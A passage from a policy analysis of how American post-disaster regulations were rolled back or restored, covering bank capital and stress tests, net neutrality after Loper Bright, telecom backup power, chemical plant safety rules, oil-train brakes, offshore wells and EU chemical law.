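The notice would cut the weight on loans to companies from 100 percent to 95 percent. At a required ratio of 7 percent, a $100 million loan would need $6.65 million of capital instead of $7 million. Home loans, which mostly carry a 50 percent weight now, would carry between 25 and 75 percent in most cases, depending on the loan's size relative to the house's value. The agencies expect the new weights to lower requirements for mid-sized holding companies by 6.1 percent and the counting of unrealized losses to raise them by 3.1 percent, a net reduction of 3.0 percent. The 3.1 percent is a long-run average. That increase would be much larger after a sharp rise in interest rates, when it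 is needed, and could vanish when rates fall, while the lower risk weights would always apply.

The rule most closely tied to SVB's failure is likely to return in a package that lowers capital requirements, under a party that opposed the rest of the 2023 package. It may have support in both parties because it is so specific. It also costs the affected banks little.

The size thresholds may move again. In June the Fed was planning to change the thresholds that trigger stricter rules, and banks hoped it would tie them to economic growth, according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026). Bowman's December testimony included a plan to update fixed-dollar thresholds in the Fed's own rules every five years. Inflation and growth push more banks over a fixed threshold, so it gets stricter without anyone voting for it. This is policy drift in the opposite direction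 from the kind Gould and Van Loo describe. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year and the total value of the economy's output by 5 percent, a $250 billion threshold would reach about $320 billion after ten years if tied to prices and about $407 billion if tied to output. Sullivan & Cromwell report that Fed governor Christopher Waller prefers tying thresholds to output for rules that depend on a bank's size.

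### Stress tests after September 2026

The Fed's annual stress test estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and the result helps set the bank's capital requirement for the following year. On September 30, 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and to invite public comment every year on its scenarios and models (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If a bank's estimated loss rises from 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets to 5 percent, its requirement will now reflect a 4 percent loss in the first year.

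Bank groups had sued the Fed over the secrecy of its models in December 2024. Supporters of the change argue that officials should not set binding requirements with models that outsiders cannot check. Critics answer that banks that know the models can arrange their assets to look safe on the test. Both points are reasonable, and the effect of the change depends on how much the Fed varies its scenarios from year to year.

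The change softened the test, but the 2026 test still took place, and the Fed left banks' capital requirements unchanged while it worked on the new rules, according to Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. Day-to-day supervision also narrowed in August, when the OCC and FDIC finalized standards telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The new standards apply a lesson from SVB's failure if its examiners spent too much time on paperwork, but ignore one if, as Barr believes, they were too timid.

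### What is left of Dodd-Frank

The fight over mid-sized banks can give the impression that little of Dodd-Frank remains. In fact Congress has left several important parts largely as it wrote them in 2010:

- the requirement that many swaps (contracts that shift financial risk from one party to another) go through clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller;
- the FDIC's power to take over and wind down a failing financial giant, which it has never used;
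- the Collins Amendment, which stops regulators from setting capital requirements for large banks below the general level;
- the permanent increase in deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor;
- rewards for people who report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission;
- the abolition of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a weak regulator of savings banks.

Some of these measures have few opponents. Small banks value deposit insurance, clearinghouses earn fees from the swaps rule, and the power to wind down a giant financial firm costs nothing until regulators use it. The Collins Amendment costs the biggest banks money, so its survival probably owes more to the difficulty of repealing a statute. Even so, the agencies have designed the 2026 capital rules so that the largest banks' new method counts as part of the general standard, which makes the amendment's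 capital floor less restrictive without changing the law.

Congress has cut back other parts of Dodd-Frank. In 2014 it removed most of a requirement that banks move some swaps trading out of their insured units, and in 2025 it lowered the cap on funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the act created. Congress also made the exemptions for mid-sized banks and the Volcker rule exemption for small banks.

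Bank capital is the best measure of the overall result. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) predicts that the new rules would reduce capital by only a few percent and leave it well above its level before the 2008 crisis, though this forecast comes from the agencies proposing the cuts. If the forecast holds, the path so far looks more like Higgs's ratchet than Coffee's sine curve, although the next boom could change that.

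Dodd-Frank also ordered regulators to restrict bank pay that encourages reckless risk-taking. They proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and some agencies tried again in 2024, but they never adopted one.

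## Telecoms: net neutrality and backup power

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular sites and apps or charging them for faster delivery. The American rules that enforced it were not a response to a disaster. They are included as a comparison case because they show how often a rule can flip when control of the White House changes but the companies, the statute and the feared harm stay much the same.

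The FCC has five members, and no more than three may come from one party. The president picks the chair, so the majority usually belongs to the president's party, sometimes after a delay. Net neutrality was not a partisan cause at first. The law firm Perkins Coie's note *Why FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* dates the FCC's first principles to 2005, when the commission under George W. Bush issued them as voluntary guidelines. In 2008 Bush's FCC tried to enforce them against Comcast, which had been slowing file-sharing traffic. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in April 2010 that the commission had not identified any legal power to do so. The FCC then wrote binding rules, and from then on every major vote on net neutrality split along party lines.

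| Order | Adopted | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | December 21, 2010 | November 2011 to January 2014 | The D.C. Circuit struck down its bans on blocking and discrimination |
| 2015 | February 26, 2015 | June 2015 to June 2018 | A Republican FCC voted to repeal it on December 14, 2017 |
| 2024 | April 25, 2024 | Never | The Sixth Circuit, an appeals court based in Cincinnati, struck it down on January 2, 2025 |

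The federal rules were lost three times and came back twice. The first return took 13 months and added a ban on paid fast lanes and a general standard of conduct. The second took more than six years and largely restored the 2015 text. Despite this high return rate, the bans on blocking were in force for only about five of the 14 years between the first order and the last court ruling. Providers' duty to disclose how they manage traffic survived throughout. The 2010 order introduced it, the court left it alone in 2014, and the 2017 repeal kept a version of it. Disclosure costs providers little, so they had less reason to fight it.

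Both chambers of Congress voted to restore the rules, but on different measures. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the FCC's repeal under the Congressional Review Act, but the House never voted on the measure. In April 2019 the House, newly under Democratic control, passed a bill to restore the 2015 rules, but the Senate never took it up.

### Carrying traffic or offering information

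The Congressional Research Service's *Net Neutrality Law* (2022) explains that the dispute depended on two definitions Congress wrote in 1996. A company sells a "telecommunications service" if it transmits information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing the information's form or content. It sells an "information service" if it offers a way to store, retrieve or make available information via telecommunications. Telecommunications companies are common carriers, like railways, so the FCC can require them to serve everyone on fair terms and at fair prices, but it has little power over information services.

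Net neutrality rules require providers to carry everyone's traffic without discrimination, as common carriers do. The statute forbids the FCC to treat a company as a common carrier unless it sells telecommunications. The D.C. Circuit struck down the 2010 bans in January 2014 because the FCC still classified broadband as an information service. The FCC responded in 2015 by reclassifying broadband as a telecommunications service.

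Both labels are plausible. Most customers want a connection that takes their requests to a website and returns whatever the site sends, much as a telephone line carries a conversation. But providers also look up web addresses for their customers and keep copies of popular pages nearby so that they load faster. Supporters of the telecommunications label treat these functions as network management, which the statute exempts, while supporters of the information label see them as parts of a single service that does more than transmit.

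Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Courts therefore did not have to choose between the two labels for broadband, and a party that won the White House could expect them to uphold its choice. In the 2005 *Brand X* case, the Supreme Court upheld the information label for cable broadband and added that the FCC could change its mind if it gave adequate reasons. The D.C. Circuit upheld the telecommunications label in 2016 and the information label in 2019.

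### How Loper Bright stopped the cycle

President Biden asked the FCC in July 2021 to consider new rules. The Senate did not confirm a third Democratic commissioner until September 2023, and the commission readopted the rules in April 2024. On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* and told judges to find the best reading of a statute for themselves.

A lottery among the appeals courts had sent the industry's lawsuit to the Sixth Circuit. According to DWT's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025), the court paused the rules on July 12, ten days before most of them would have taken effect, extended the pause on August 1, and heard the case on October 31. In January, the judges unanimously held that broadband is an information service because providers plainly offer customers the capability to get information, even when other companies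 supply it. Defenders of the FCC object that a telephone also lets a caller retrieve information, such as a recorded weather forecast, yet telephone service isn't considered an information service.

The Sixth Circuit wrote that "[a]pplying Loper Bright means we can end the FCC's vacillations" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference*, 2025). The Supreme Court had said that its new approach did not reopen old cases upholding "specific agency actions". According to the same paper, the Sixth Circuit took this to protect only the particular order a court had approved, so it did not consider itself bound by *Brand X* when it reviewed the new 2024 order.

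If other courts agree, repealing a rule does more damage than it used to. The D.C. Circuit approved the 2015 order in 2016, and that approval could have kept protecting the order if nobody had repealed it. But the FCC did repeal it, and when a later FCC issued much the same rules, the approval no longer counted. Supporters of any rule that rests on an old, ambiguous statute now face the same problem.

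The ruling nearly settles the question. The court refused a rehearing, and its decision took effect on March 20, 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). In July the FCC deleted the invalidated rules from its rulebook. On August 8, the advocacy groups that had defended the rules announced that they would not go to the Supreme Court. In Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025), one of their lawyers says the decision conflicts with those of two other appeals courts and expects to raise the question in a later case. That would need a Democratic FCC willing to try again, and the Supreme Court that decided *Loper Bright* might well side with the Sixth Circuit. Congress could settle the matter by rewriting the definitions.

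*Loper Bright* stops only the cycles in which each new administration gives the same words in a statute a new meaning. An agency with clear power over a subject can still tighten and loosen its rules as its policy changes, which is why the chemical accident rule can keep changing. The decision also does not always favor companies. If the Sixth Circuit had read the statute the other way, later Republican commissions could have dropped the net neutrality rules but could not have reclassified broadband to exempt it from the rest of the law on common carriers.

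### California takes over

When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it also tried to bar states from writing their own. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal in 2019 but struck down that ban. An agency cannot pre-empt state law in a field it has no power to regulate, so the FCC had given up its strongest means of blocking state rules when it disclaimed authority over broadband.

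Washington State passed a net neutrality law in March 2018, and California passed a stricter one that September. The Justice Department sued California the day the governor signed it. The state agreed to delay enforcement during the federal litigation. The Biden administration dropped the suit in February 2021, and the law became enforceable the next month. In January 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block the law. These state laws do not depend on the FCC, so they remained in force after the 2025 ruling.

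In response to the California law, AT&T and Verizon promptly stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits, according to Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor and prominent supporter of net neutrality (*California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, 2026). AT&T dropped the practice nationwide, saying that the internet does not recognize state borders.

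Supporters of the 2017 repeal point out that the widespread blocking its critics predicted never came. Van Schewick attributes this to the threat of enforcement. State laws and the chance that federal rules would return may both have deterred providers, but so may competition and the fear of bad publicity, and the evidence does not show which did. This uncertainty also makes it harder to argue for restoring the federal rules, because state laws that work prevent the harm that might have persuaded Congress to act.

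The net neutrality debate involved a disaster once, in the summer of 2018. Verizon severely slowed the mobile connection of Santa Clara County firefighters who were helping to fight the Mendocino Complex Fire. The company wanted them to move to a more expensive plan, and later called the slowdown a customer-service mistake. The repealed federal rules might not have prevented it, because they banned slowing particular content, apps and devices, not slowing a customer who had used up a data allowance. California addressed this gap in 2019 with a law against slowing first responders' connections in an emergency.

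### The broadband grant condition

Congress created a $42.45 billion program in 2021 to extend broadband to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, announced in October 2025 that companies receiving the money would be exempt from state net neutrality and price laws. The new grant terms followed on November 18, and California had to decide in 2026 whether to accept them.

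Condition 50 requires a state to promise not to enforce net neutrality laws, or any law regulating the "rates, terms, and conditions" of broadband, against a funded provider or its affiliates anywhere in the state. The promise lasts through construction and for ten years after the year in which the grant closes, a total of 14 years according to van Schewick. According to NTIA's leaflet for providers, *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), states must copy the clause word for word into every grant contract, which gives each provider its own right to enforce it.

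In the terms themselves, NTIA (2025) argues that state regulation deters investment and raises costs, and that a provider weakened by it in one town might default on a subsidized project in another. It adds that because Congress barred the agency from regulating broadband prices, letting states do so would contradict Congress's intent. This last argument is weak, because a limit on a federal agency does not imply a limit on the states, and the same statute requires funded providers to offer a low-cost plan. The argument about costs is more plausible for a small rural company than for the five national companies, led by Comcast and AT&T, that van Schewick calculates would receive about 69 percent of the money in California.

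A state can refuse the grant, so the condition does not legally pre-empt state law. It could still have a similar effect while leaving the law on the books, and it would also cover rules that California has not yet written. A California Assembly member had already dropped a bill to cap prices for poorer households in 2025 after federal officials warned that it could cost the state its grant, according to Randall's *California lawmaker drops push for affordable broadband*. The administration has also tried to use the program against state AI laws.

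NTIA awarded California $1.42 billion on August 31, 2026, to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Van Schewick urged the state to challenge the condition in court before accepting. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California instead became the last state to take the money. In a November 2 letter, the state's Public Utilities Commission accepted the award but reserved its legal objections and said it could not waive its duties under state law. NTIA replied that the letter did not change the agreement.

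Neenan (2026) reported on November 5, in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, that the administration was giving the state's concerns little weight. The next step is to sign contracts with providers. The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026) notes that the commission will sign them only if the disagreements are resolved, while NTIA treats any contract without the clause as a breach. Until one side gives way, California keeps its law but may not be able to spend the money.

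### The backup-power rule after Katrina

The FCC's backup-power rule for telephone networks followed a disaster, and it disappeared without a change in the party controlling the commission. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, and knocked out more than three million telephone lines. Some equipment that had survived the wind and water failed when its batteries ran down or its generators ran out of fuel. An expert panel reported to the FCC in June 2006. On May 31, 2007, the commission, then under a Republican chair, ordered all but the smaller telephone companies to keep 24 hours of backup power at their central offices and eight hours at cell sites and other remote equipment.

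Wireless companies objected that the FCC had never properly proposed the rule, that some rooftops could not bear heavier batteries, and that some leases and safety codes forbade them. In October 2007 the FCC exempted sites where the law, safety or an existing contract prevented compliance, but required companies to report which sites complied and which did not. The companies sued, and the D.C. Circuit suspended the rule in February 2008.

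The rule stalled over its reporting requirement. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it collects information from companies. On November 28, 2008, the office refused, objecting that the FCC had not sought comment on the reports or shown that they would be useful. As an independent commission, the FCC could have overridden the refusal by majority vote, but it told the court that it would propose a new rule instead. The court dismissed the case as moot in July 2009.

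Officials serving the same president who had appointed the FCC's majority blocked the safety rule, so it ended without a repeal or a court ruling on its merits. Democrats took over the commission in 2009 but did not restore the rule. In April 2011, before another disaster had put pressure on them, they opened an inquiry into backup power, which led to no general requirement.

### What came back after later storms and fires

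A violent line of thunderstorms in June 2012 disrupted 77 emergency call centers, which served more than 3.6 million people. In December 2013 the FCC began requiring the companies that connect 911 calls to certify each year that they had taken reliable measures. The benchmark for backup power is 24 hours for central offices that serve a call center directly, the same as in the 2007 rule, and 72 hours for offices that route 911 calls. Companies can certify an alternative instead, so the rule is less strict than the 2007 one. It also does not cover ordinary cell sites.

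Traditional copper telephone lines carry their own power, but home phones that run over fiber or cable stop working when the house loses electricity. In August 2015 the FCC required providers to offer customers eight hours of backup power, and later 24 hours, at the customer's expense. The rule expired under its sunset clause on September 1, 2025.

The FCC mostly relied on cooperation for cell sites. Hurricane Sandy put about a quarter of the sites in its path out of service in October 2012, and the FCC later proposed making carriers publish how many of their sites kept working in a disaster. The carriers offered a voluntary agreement in 2016, and the FCC dropped the proposal. It made much of that agreement mandatory in July 2022, after Hurricane Ida. Carriers must now let rivals' customers use their networks in a disaster and help one another with repairs. The FCC had asked in 2021 whether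 to require backup power as well, but the 2022 rules did not include it.

California came closest to bringing the Katrina rule back. In October 2019, electric companies shut off power across much of the state to keep their lines from starting fires, and on October 28 some 874 cell sites were down, including more than half of those in Marin County. In July 2020 the Public Utilities Commission ordered wireless companies to keep service running for 72 hours after a power failure in areas of high fire risk. That is nine times as long as the FCC rule had required for cell sites, though over a much smaller area. The commission extended the requirement to wired networks in February 2021.

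Whether the Katrina rule returned therefore depends on what counts as a return. Its national requirement for cell sites has been gone for 18 years. A narrower federal rule came about five years after the budget office blocked the original, and a state rule for cell sites came nearly 12 years after the block. Each followed a new disaster, as Birkland's theory would predict, and addressed the latest failure more than the one in 2005.

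The grant condition may also apply to these rules. Van Schewick counts California's requirements to keep people connected in a disaster among the protections at risk. NTIA's clause refers to the "terms, and conditions" of broadband service and does not mention batteries or generators, so California could argue that it doesn't cover a backup-power duty. If that argument failed, the state could not enforce the duty against the broadband service of AT&T or Verizon, which run two of its three major wireless networks.

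## Chemical plants, oil trains and offshore wells

Between September 2018 and December 2019, the Trump administration loosened three American rules adopted after industrial disasters. The Biden administration restored most of the chemical accident rule and part of the offshore well rule, but not the requirement for electronic brakes on oil trains. Because the same two administrations handled all three rules, a change of party cannot by itself explain the different outcomes.

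### From Bhopal to West, Texas

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. The next summer a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia left more than 100 people needing treatment. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that makes companies tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they hold. That law is still in force. EPA amended its reporting rules in June 2026, according to AIHA's *EPA Revises Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Regulations* (2026), a note from an association of workplace health specialists.

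In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, moving from disclosure to prevention. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a standard to protect workers in 1992, and EPA followed in 1996 with its Risk Management Program to protect people living nearby. Under the EPA program, a plant that holds more than a set amount of a listed chemical must estimate its worst possible release, run a prevention program, plan for emergencies and file a summary with EPA. The duties come in three levels. Plants with no recent accident that caused harm off-site and no homes or schools within reach of a worst-case release have the fewest, and refineries and most chemical plants have the most.

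In 1999 Congress exempted propane and other fuels sold at retail and limited public access to the worst-case scenarios, partly for fear that terrorists would use them. It has not reversed either change. The rest of the 1996 program has survived, and later disputes have been about additions to it.

The program did not cover ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded at West in 2013, although the depot had filed a plan for its ammonia tanks. EPA did not add ammonium nitrate to the program's list in 2017 or in 2024. In 2017 it said it would wait to see whether other agencies changed their own rules, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases Final RMP Amendments*. Companies also objected that the fire was deliberate. Federal investigators had announced this in May 2016, while EPA was taking comments on its proposal, though the Chemical Safety Board had been unable to determine the cause.

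### The delay and the rollback

A group of state attorneys general, led by Scott Pruitt of Oklahoma, also objected that the proposal would put sensitive information in the wrong hands. EPA dropped some of the information-sharing duties from the final version to meet these concerns, according to a legal note on JD Supra. Pruitt, whom Trump chose to run EPA, still suspended the rule, first for three months in March 2017 and then until February 2019.

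The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in August 2018 that the longer delay was unlawful. The Clean Air Act lets EPA suspend a rule for three months while it reconsiders, and the court held that the agency could not use its general rulemaking power to get around that limit. But the judges said EPA could still change the rule's substance if it gave adequate reasons. EPA cites that passage as part of its authority for the rollback it proposed in 2026.

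The delay lasted one year and 191 days, during which at least 73 chemical incidents became public, according to Earthjustice's *A Disaster In The Making*. That count is weak evidence of the harm the delay caused, because companies did not have to meet most of the new prevention duties until March 2021, and EPA had rescinded them by then. The 2019 rollback kept the duties to coordinate with local emergency services and hold drills, with some changes.

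### What came back in 2024

The 2024 rule restored most of what EPA had removed, though it narrowed some of the old duties. It also added duties that were not in the 2017 rule.

| Duty | 2017 rule | 2024 rule | February 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study safer technology | Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills | Refineries and chemical plants | Only newly built high-hazard processes, in any industry |
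| Assess whether the safest designs are practical | The same three industries | A higher-risk group of refineries and chemical plants | Dropped |
| Adopt at least one safeguard | Not required | The same higher-risk group | Dropped |
| Hire an outside auditor | After one reportable accident | After one reportable accident | Dropped, or kept for ten years for plants with two accidents in five years |
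| Find an accident's root causes | After accidents and near misses | After reportable accidents | No change proposed |
| Give safety information on request | To any member of the public | To people who live, work or spend much time within six miles | Cut back |
| Let workers stop unsafe work and report hazards anonymously | Not required | Required | Cut back |

The 2024 rule did not restore the 2017 provisions on paper mills, near misses and requests from people outside the six-mile zone. The higher-risk group is plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make gasoline, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard review. These plants have to do more than they would have under the 2017 rule, which required companies only to study safer technology. EPA estimated the 2017 rule's cost at about $130 million a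 year and the 2024 rule's at $257 million.

On paper, this is a strong case of reinstatement, but the timing made it fragile. EPA took more than three years to write each version and gave companies at least three more to comply with the main duties. Even if a president starts work on the first day, such duties will apply before the president's party leaves office only if it wins again or the agency sets shorter deadlines. EPA now argues that acting before the 2027 deadline will avoid disrupting companies that have begun to rely on the rule.

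### The rule's status in late 2026

The 2024 rule is still law. EPA denied an industry request to reconsider it in December 2024, then announced in March 2025, under Trump, that it would. It published the rollback proposal on February 24, 2026, and took comments until May 11, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, a web page last updated in August. The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of the year, according to its *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). EPA does not appear to have published one by early December. Most of the contested requirements are due to take effect on May 10, 2027, and companies have until May 2028 to update the plans they file.

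Two weeks after comments closed on EPA's proposed rollback, a chemical tank in greater Los Angeles was at risk of exploding over the Memorial Day weekend, and 50,000 residents had to evacuate. LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*, a commentary opposing the rollback, counts four chemical disasters in the area that weekend. EPA did not withdraw the proposal in response, just as the Port Neches explosions had not stopped the rollback in 2019. Birkland's theory allows for this, since an event needs a receptive audience in government as well as public attention to change policy. Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who has campaigned for a stronger rule for six years, compares the process to a "never-ending game of ping pong" in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (2026).

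### Are the chemical duties worth the cost?

Companies have a serious argument against the duty to adopt safeguards, which accounts for about two-thirds of the 2024 rule's cost. In its 2026 proposal EPA asks how much harm the duty would have to prevent to pay for itself:

break-even reduction = yearly cost of the duty ÷ yearly harm from accidents at the plants covered.

The duty costs about $169 million a year. Accidents at the 662 plants it covers caused about $278 million of measured harm a year between 2014 and 2023, so the duty would have to prevent about 60 percent of that harm to break even. Including the studies that companies must do first raises the cost to $209 million and the break-even point to 75 percent. EPA says it knows of no data suggesting that the duty would prevent even half of the harm.

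The calculation leaves out some kinds of harm, as EPA acknowledges in a footnote. A ten-year record may also be too short to include the worst possible accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these plants together have a 2 percent chance each year of a disaster costing $10 billion. That adds $200 million a year to the expected harm and lowers the break-even point from 75 percent to about 44 percent, which is still a lot to expect from one new safeguard per review.

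The agency's argument that most of these plants are already safe is weaker. It says they had only 91 of the 335 accidents that caused harm off-site between 2014 and 2023. But they make up less than 6 percent of all registered plants, so they had such accidents about six times as often as the others. Part of that difference arises because one way for a plant to enter the group is to have an accident. EPA also notes that six of the 43 refineries using hydrofluoric acid accounted for 89 percent of the accident costs at those refineries, and concludes that the rest are managing the risk. A supporter of the rule would answer that nobody knew in advance which six they would be. But converting a refinery to another process can cost up to $900 million.

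There is little direct evidence on whether safer-technology rules prevent accidents. New Jersey already had one, and in 2019 EPA justified its rollback partly by showing that accident rates were no lower in places with such rules. In 2022 the agency responded to its own analysis that New Jersey had only zero to two relevant accidents a year, too few to reveal an effect, and relied instead on case studies and the views of the Chemical Safety Board. Reportable accidents across the 1996 program fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, mostly while the disputed duties were not in force. This supports the companies' claim that the program was working, though it can't show how much further accidents would have fallen under a stricter one.

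Industry groups also warn that replacing a familiar chemical can introduce hazards that a plant's staff don't know how to manage. That is a reason for caution about requiring substitution, but not about requiring outside audits, which cost at most $7.5 million a year. The proposal would also remove the duty to record why a company declined certain safety recommendations, which costs about $130,000 a year nationwide. EPA justifies removing these inexpensive duties mainly by citing the lack of proof that they work and its wish to match OSHA's standard. Earthjustice counts 113 deaths, 20,150 people injured or seeking treatment and $6.74 billion in property damage at plants in the program since 2004.

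### The chemical security program

The federal program to protect chemical plants from terrorists ended in July 2023, days after the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Congress had authorized the program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), in 2006, five years after the September 11 attacks, and the Department of Homeland Security began to enforce it in 2007. High-risk plants had to meet standards on matters such as fences, cybersecurity and the vetting of staff. The law had an expiry date, which Congress extended several times. In 2023, with days left, the Senate could pass another extension quickly only if no senator objected. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, saying that Congress should first check whether the program duplicated others.

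The industry's main lobby, the American Chemistry Council, had asked Congress to renew the program, so the program's lapse does not fit Coffee's fear that an industry will use expiry dates to kill rules it dislikes. The council's members had already paid for the security measures, and the program let them have employees checked against the terrorist watchlist, which only the government can do. Pierson would expect such support to protect a rule, and it might have done so if opponents had needed to pass a repeal rather than let the program expire.

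Congress has not revived CFATS. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from Congress's auditors, describes the program as discontinued, with plants now managing their own security risks. About 89 million people lived or worked near a high-risk plant in 2025. GAO recommended that the department offer voluntary vetting, and in May 2026 officials were still exploring whether they had the legal power to do so. The number of staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and the loss of inspectors makes the program harder to restart.

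### Brakes for oil trains

On July 6, 2013, an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. In May 2015 the US Transportation Department issued rules requiring stronger tank cars and lower speeds for oil trains and, on some of them, electronically controlled brakes. These brakes act on every car at once. On an ordinary freight train, the signal to brake travels down an air pipe, so the rear cars start to slow several seconds after the front ones and push into them.

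The railroads objected that the brakes cost too much for an uncertain gain. They also had a point about Lac-Mégantic, because faster braking helps a moving train, and that train had rolled away after its engineer set too few hand brakes. In December 2015 Congress ordered new tests and told the department to repeal the brake requirement if its costs exceeded its benefits. President Obama signed that law, so the requirement was already at risk of repeal before Trump took office.

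The department had estimated in 2015 that the brakes would prevent between $470 million and $1.1 billion of damage over 20 years. Under Trump it cut its estimate to between $131 million and $374 million, partly because it expected railroads to carry less oil, and it repealed the requirement in September 2018. That December the Associated Press found that the department had left out up to $117 million of damage the brakes would prevent in the most common kind of derailment. Officials admitted the mistake but said the costs still exceeded the benefits. The administration had also cited a lack of research showing that the brakes were better, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Regulatory Rollback Targets Safety Rules Prompted by Industrial Disasters* (2019).

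On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Officials then burned off vinyl chloride from five of its tank cars. The electronic brake requirement repealed in 2018 would not have applied to this train, although many commentators blamed the repeal. The requirement covered trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid, and this mixed freight train had three, according to Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board. Vinyl chloride did not count because the rules class it as a flammable gas. Electronic brakes might have reduced the pile-up, but they could not have prevented the bearing failure.

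The brake requirement still did not return, although Democrats held the White House and the accident dominated the news for weeks. Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg said that the 2015 law constrained the department. That law set a cost test, which the brakes had already failed, whereas EPA's statute has no such test for chemical rules. A bill from Ohio's two senators, one from each party, focused on trackside detectors for overheated bearings, crew sizes and fines. It passed a Senate committee in May 2023 but never got a floor vote.

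Another response to Lac-Mégantic, a minimum crew size, was dropped and later revived. The train had a crew of one, and in 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed that most trains carry at least two crew members. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a version of it in April 2024. Strictly counted, this is a late adoption, because the 2016 proposal never became a rule. Unions campaigned for the crew rule throughout, but no comparable group defended the brake requirement. The requirement for stronger tank cars survived, and Congress extended it to more trains in the same law that put the brake requirement at risk.

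### Offshore wells

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days, partly because the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal a well in an emergency, failed. The Interior Department took six years to issue a full well-control rule. The rule set standards for blowout preventers, required outside experts to certify them, and made companies monitor high-risk drilling from shore in real time.

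The department estimated that the rule would cost about $890 million over ten years. An industry-commissioned study of the draft put the cost above $30 billion, largely because it assumed the rule would make many wells impossible to drill. Much of the difference between the estimates came from one provision, the "safe drilling margin", which sets the minimum gap between the pressure needed to control a well and the pressure that would fracture the surrounding rock.

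In May 2019 Interior rewrote about a fifth of the rule, according to Insurance Journal. It eased the requirements for real-time monitoring and outside certification. It kept the drilling margin despite pressure to remove it, but let companies ask for exceptions earlier. Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum, a think tank aligned with Republicans, defended such rollbacks as the product of hindsight, arguing that regulators who act soon after a disaster may go further than later information justifies. His explanation is plausible here, because the administration kept about four-fifths of the rule.

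In August 2023, Interior restored some of the requirements it had removed. Companies again had to report equipment failures directly to the government and start investigating them sooner, and the department tightened the wording on how much pressure a blowout preventer must be able to seal against. It did not restore the detailed requirements for real-time monitoring. The 2023 changes were in force when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Their status since then is less certain, but Interior can remove them only through another rulemaking.

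The rollback after Japan's Fukushima accident went further. In January 2019 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted 3–2 to remove the main flood and earthquake upgrades from a planned rule for American reactors. The industry argued that backup pumps and generators in concrete bunkers were enough. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that this ignored the growing risk of severe floods.

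### Why Europe kept its rules

European chemical law has not gone through these reversals. In July 1976 a plant near Milan released a cloud containing dioxin over Seveso. Nobody died at the time, but the authorities evacuated more than 700 people and slaughtered tens of thousands of animals. A 1982 European directive required companies to identify major hazards, prepare safety reports and plan for emergencies. Governments tightened it after Bhopal and after a 1986 warehouse fire in Basel that poisoned the Rhine, and in 1996 they replaced it with a stricter version that added regular inspections and limits on building near dangerous plants.

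In September 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer factory in Toulouse, France, killing about 30 people. Two years later the EU widened the directive's coverage of ammonium nitrate and lowered some of the quantities that trigger its duties. EPA still has not listed the chemical, more than 13 years after the West explosion. The EU wrote the third directive, in 2012, because it had changed how it classifies chemicals and needed to rewrite the list of covered substances. Lawmakers also used the revision to strengthen inspections and the public's right to information.

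This stability is partly procedural, because EU law is hard to reverse after one election. Even if the EU repealed a law, 27 sets of national rules would stay in force until each parliament acted. Companies that operate in several countries have some reason to prefer one common standard to 27 national ones. But the EU does loosen rules. In 2025 it postponed sustainability reporting duties for thousands of companies before they had to comply, which suggests that new duties are vulnerable in Europe too.

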